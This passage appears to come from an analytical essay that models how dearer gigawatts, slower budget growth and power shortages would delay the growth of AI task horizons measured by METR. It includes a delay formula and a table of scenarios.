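For METR's own tasks, the slowdown in OpenAI's compute plan matters much less at the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability around September 2027, before the slowdown begins. At 80% reliability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours in early 2026, according to Naam. At the same pace, 5.4 more doublings would extend the 80% horizon to a month by about the end of 2027. The seven-year delay therefore depends on a doubling time that was already out of date by late 2026.

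### From a dearer gigawatt to a later model

Suppose the price of a gigawatt rises by 20% for the same chips, so that computation also costs 20% more than planned. A developer with a fixed research budget gets 17% less compute. If its compute normally grows fivefold a year, it needs about six weeks of growth to make up the loss, and under the proportional rule each later model arrives about six weeks late. In general:

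delay in months = 12 × e × ln(price after ÷ price before) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)

Here e is the developer's price elasticity of demand for compute, which is 1 when its budget is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer spends more to protect its research, and the delay is about three weeks. With a fixed budget, a 50% price rise delays the developer by three months, and a doubling delays it by just over five months.

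Price increases that continue year after year do more damage, as does slower growth in budgets. The next table shows how long it would take to lengthen the horizon from 27 to 167 hours in several cases, under these assumptions:

- At normal prices, research compute grows fivefold a year, because budgets grow 3.4-fold and each dollar buys 45% more operations.
- Research keeps the same share of total compute, and training and experiments grow together.
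- Developers don't raise their budgets when prices rise.
- The doubling time is 3.6 months when compute grows fivefold a year.
- In the last column, algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute and improve independently of it.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in research compute | Time under the proportional rule | Time if algorithms are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prices and budgets | 5-fold | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |
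| A gigawatt becomes 20% dearer, once | 5-fold, after a 17% loss | 10.8 months | 10.1 months |
| A gigawatt's price rises each year as fast as the work it can do | 3.4-fold | 12.3 months | 10.7 months |
| Normal prices, but budgets grow 38% a year | 2-fold | 22 months | 13.2 months |
| Budgets grow 38% a year and prices rise as in the third row | 1.4-fold | 47 months | 15.8 months |

The 38% is Morgan Stanley's May forecast for capex growth in 2027. Research budgets have grown much faster than that, but they can't outgrow the industry's total spending for ever. Anthropic already uses about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work. If it stopped serving customers, it would gain only about three months of normal growth in research compute and lose the revenue that pays for it.

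The third row takes the extreme case in which hardware gets no cheaper per operation, yet this adds less than three months when budgets are growing 3.4-fold. When budgets grow by 38%, the same price increases add about 25 months under the proportional rule, because cheaper computation would otherwise have supplied more than half of the growth in compute. Expensive hardware will therefore matter more in the later years of the build-out, when spending growth has to slow, than it did in 2026.

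None of these delays would begin immediately, because developers have already reserved most of the chips they will use over the next nine months. A price rise now would mainly affect a later step of the same size, such as the one from 167 hours to about 1,000.

If a power shortage made all new research capacity open six months late, compute would always be six months behind schedule, and under the proportional rule each model would arrive six months late. That is slightly longer than the delay a doubling in the price of compute would cause.
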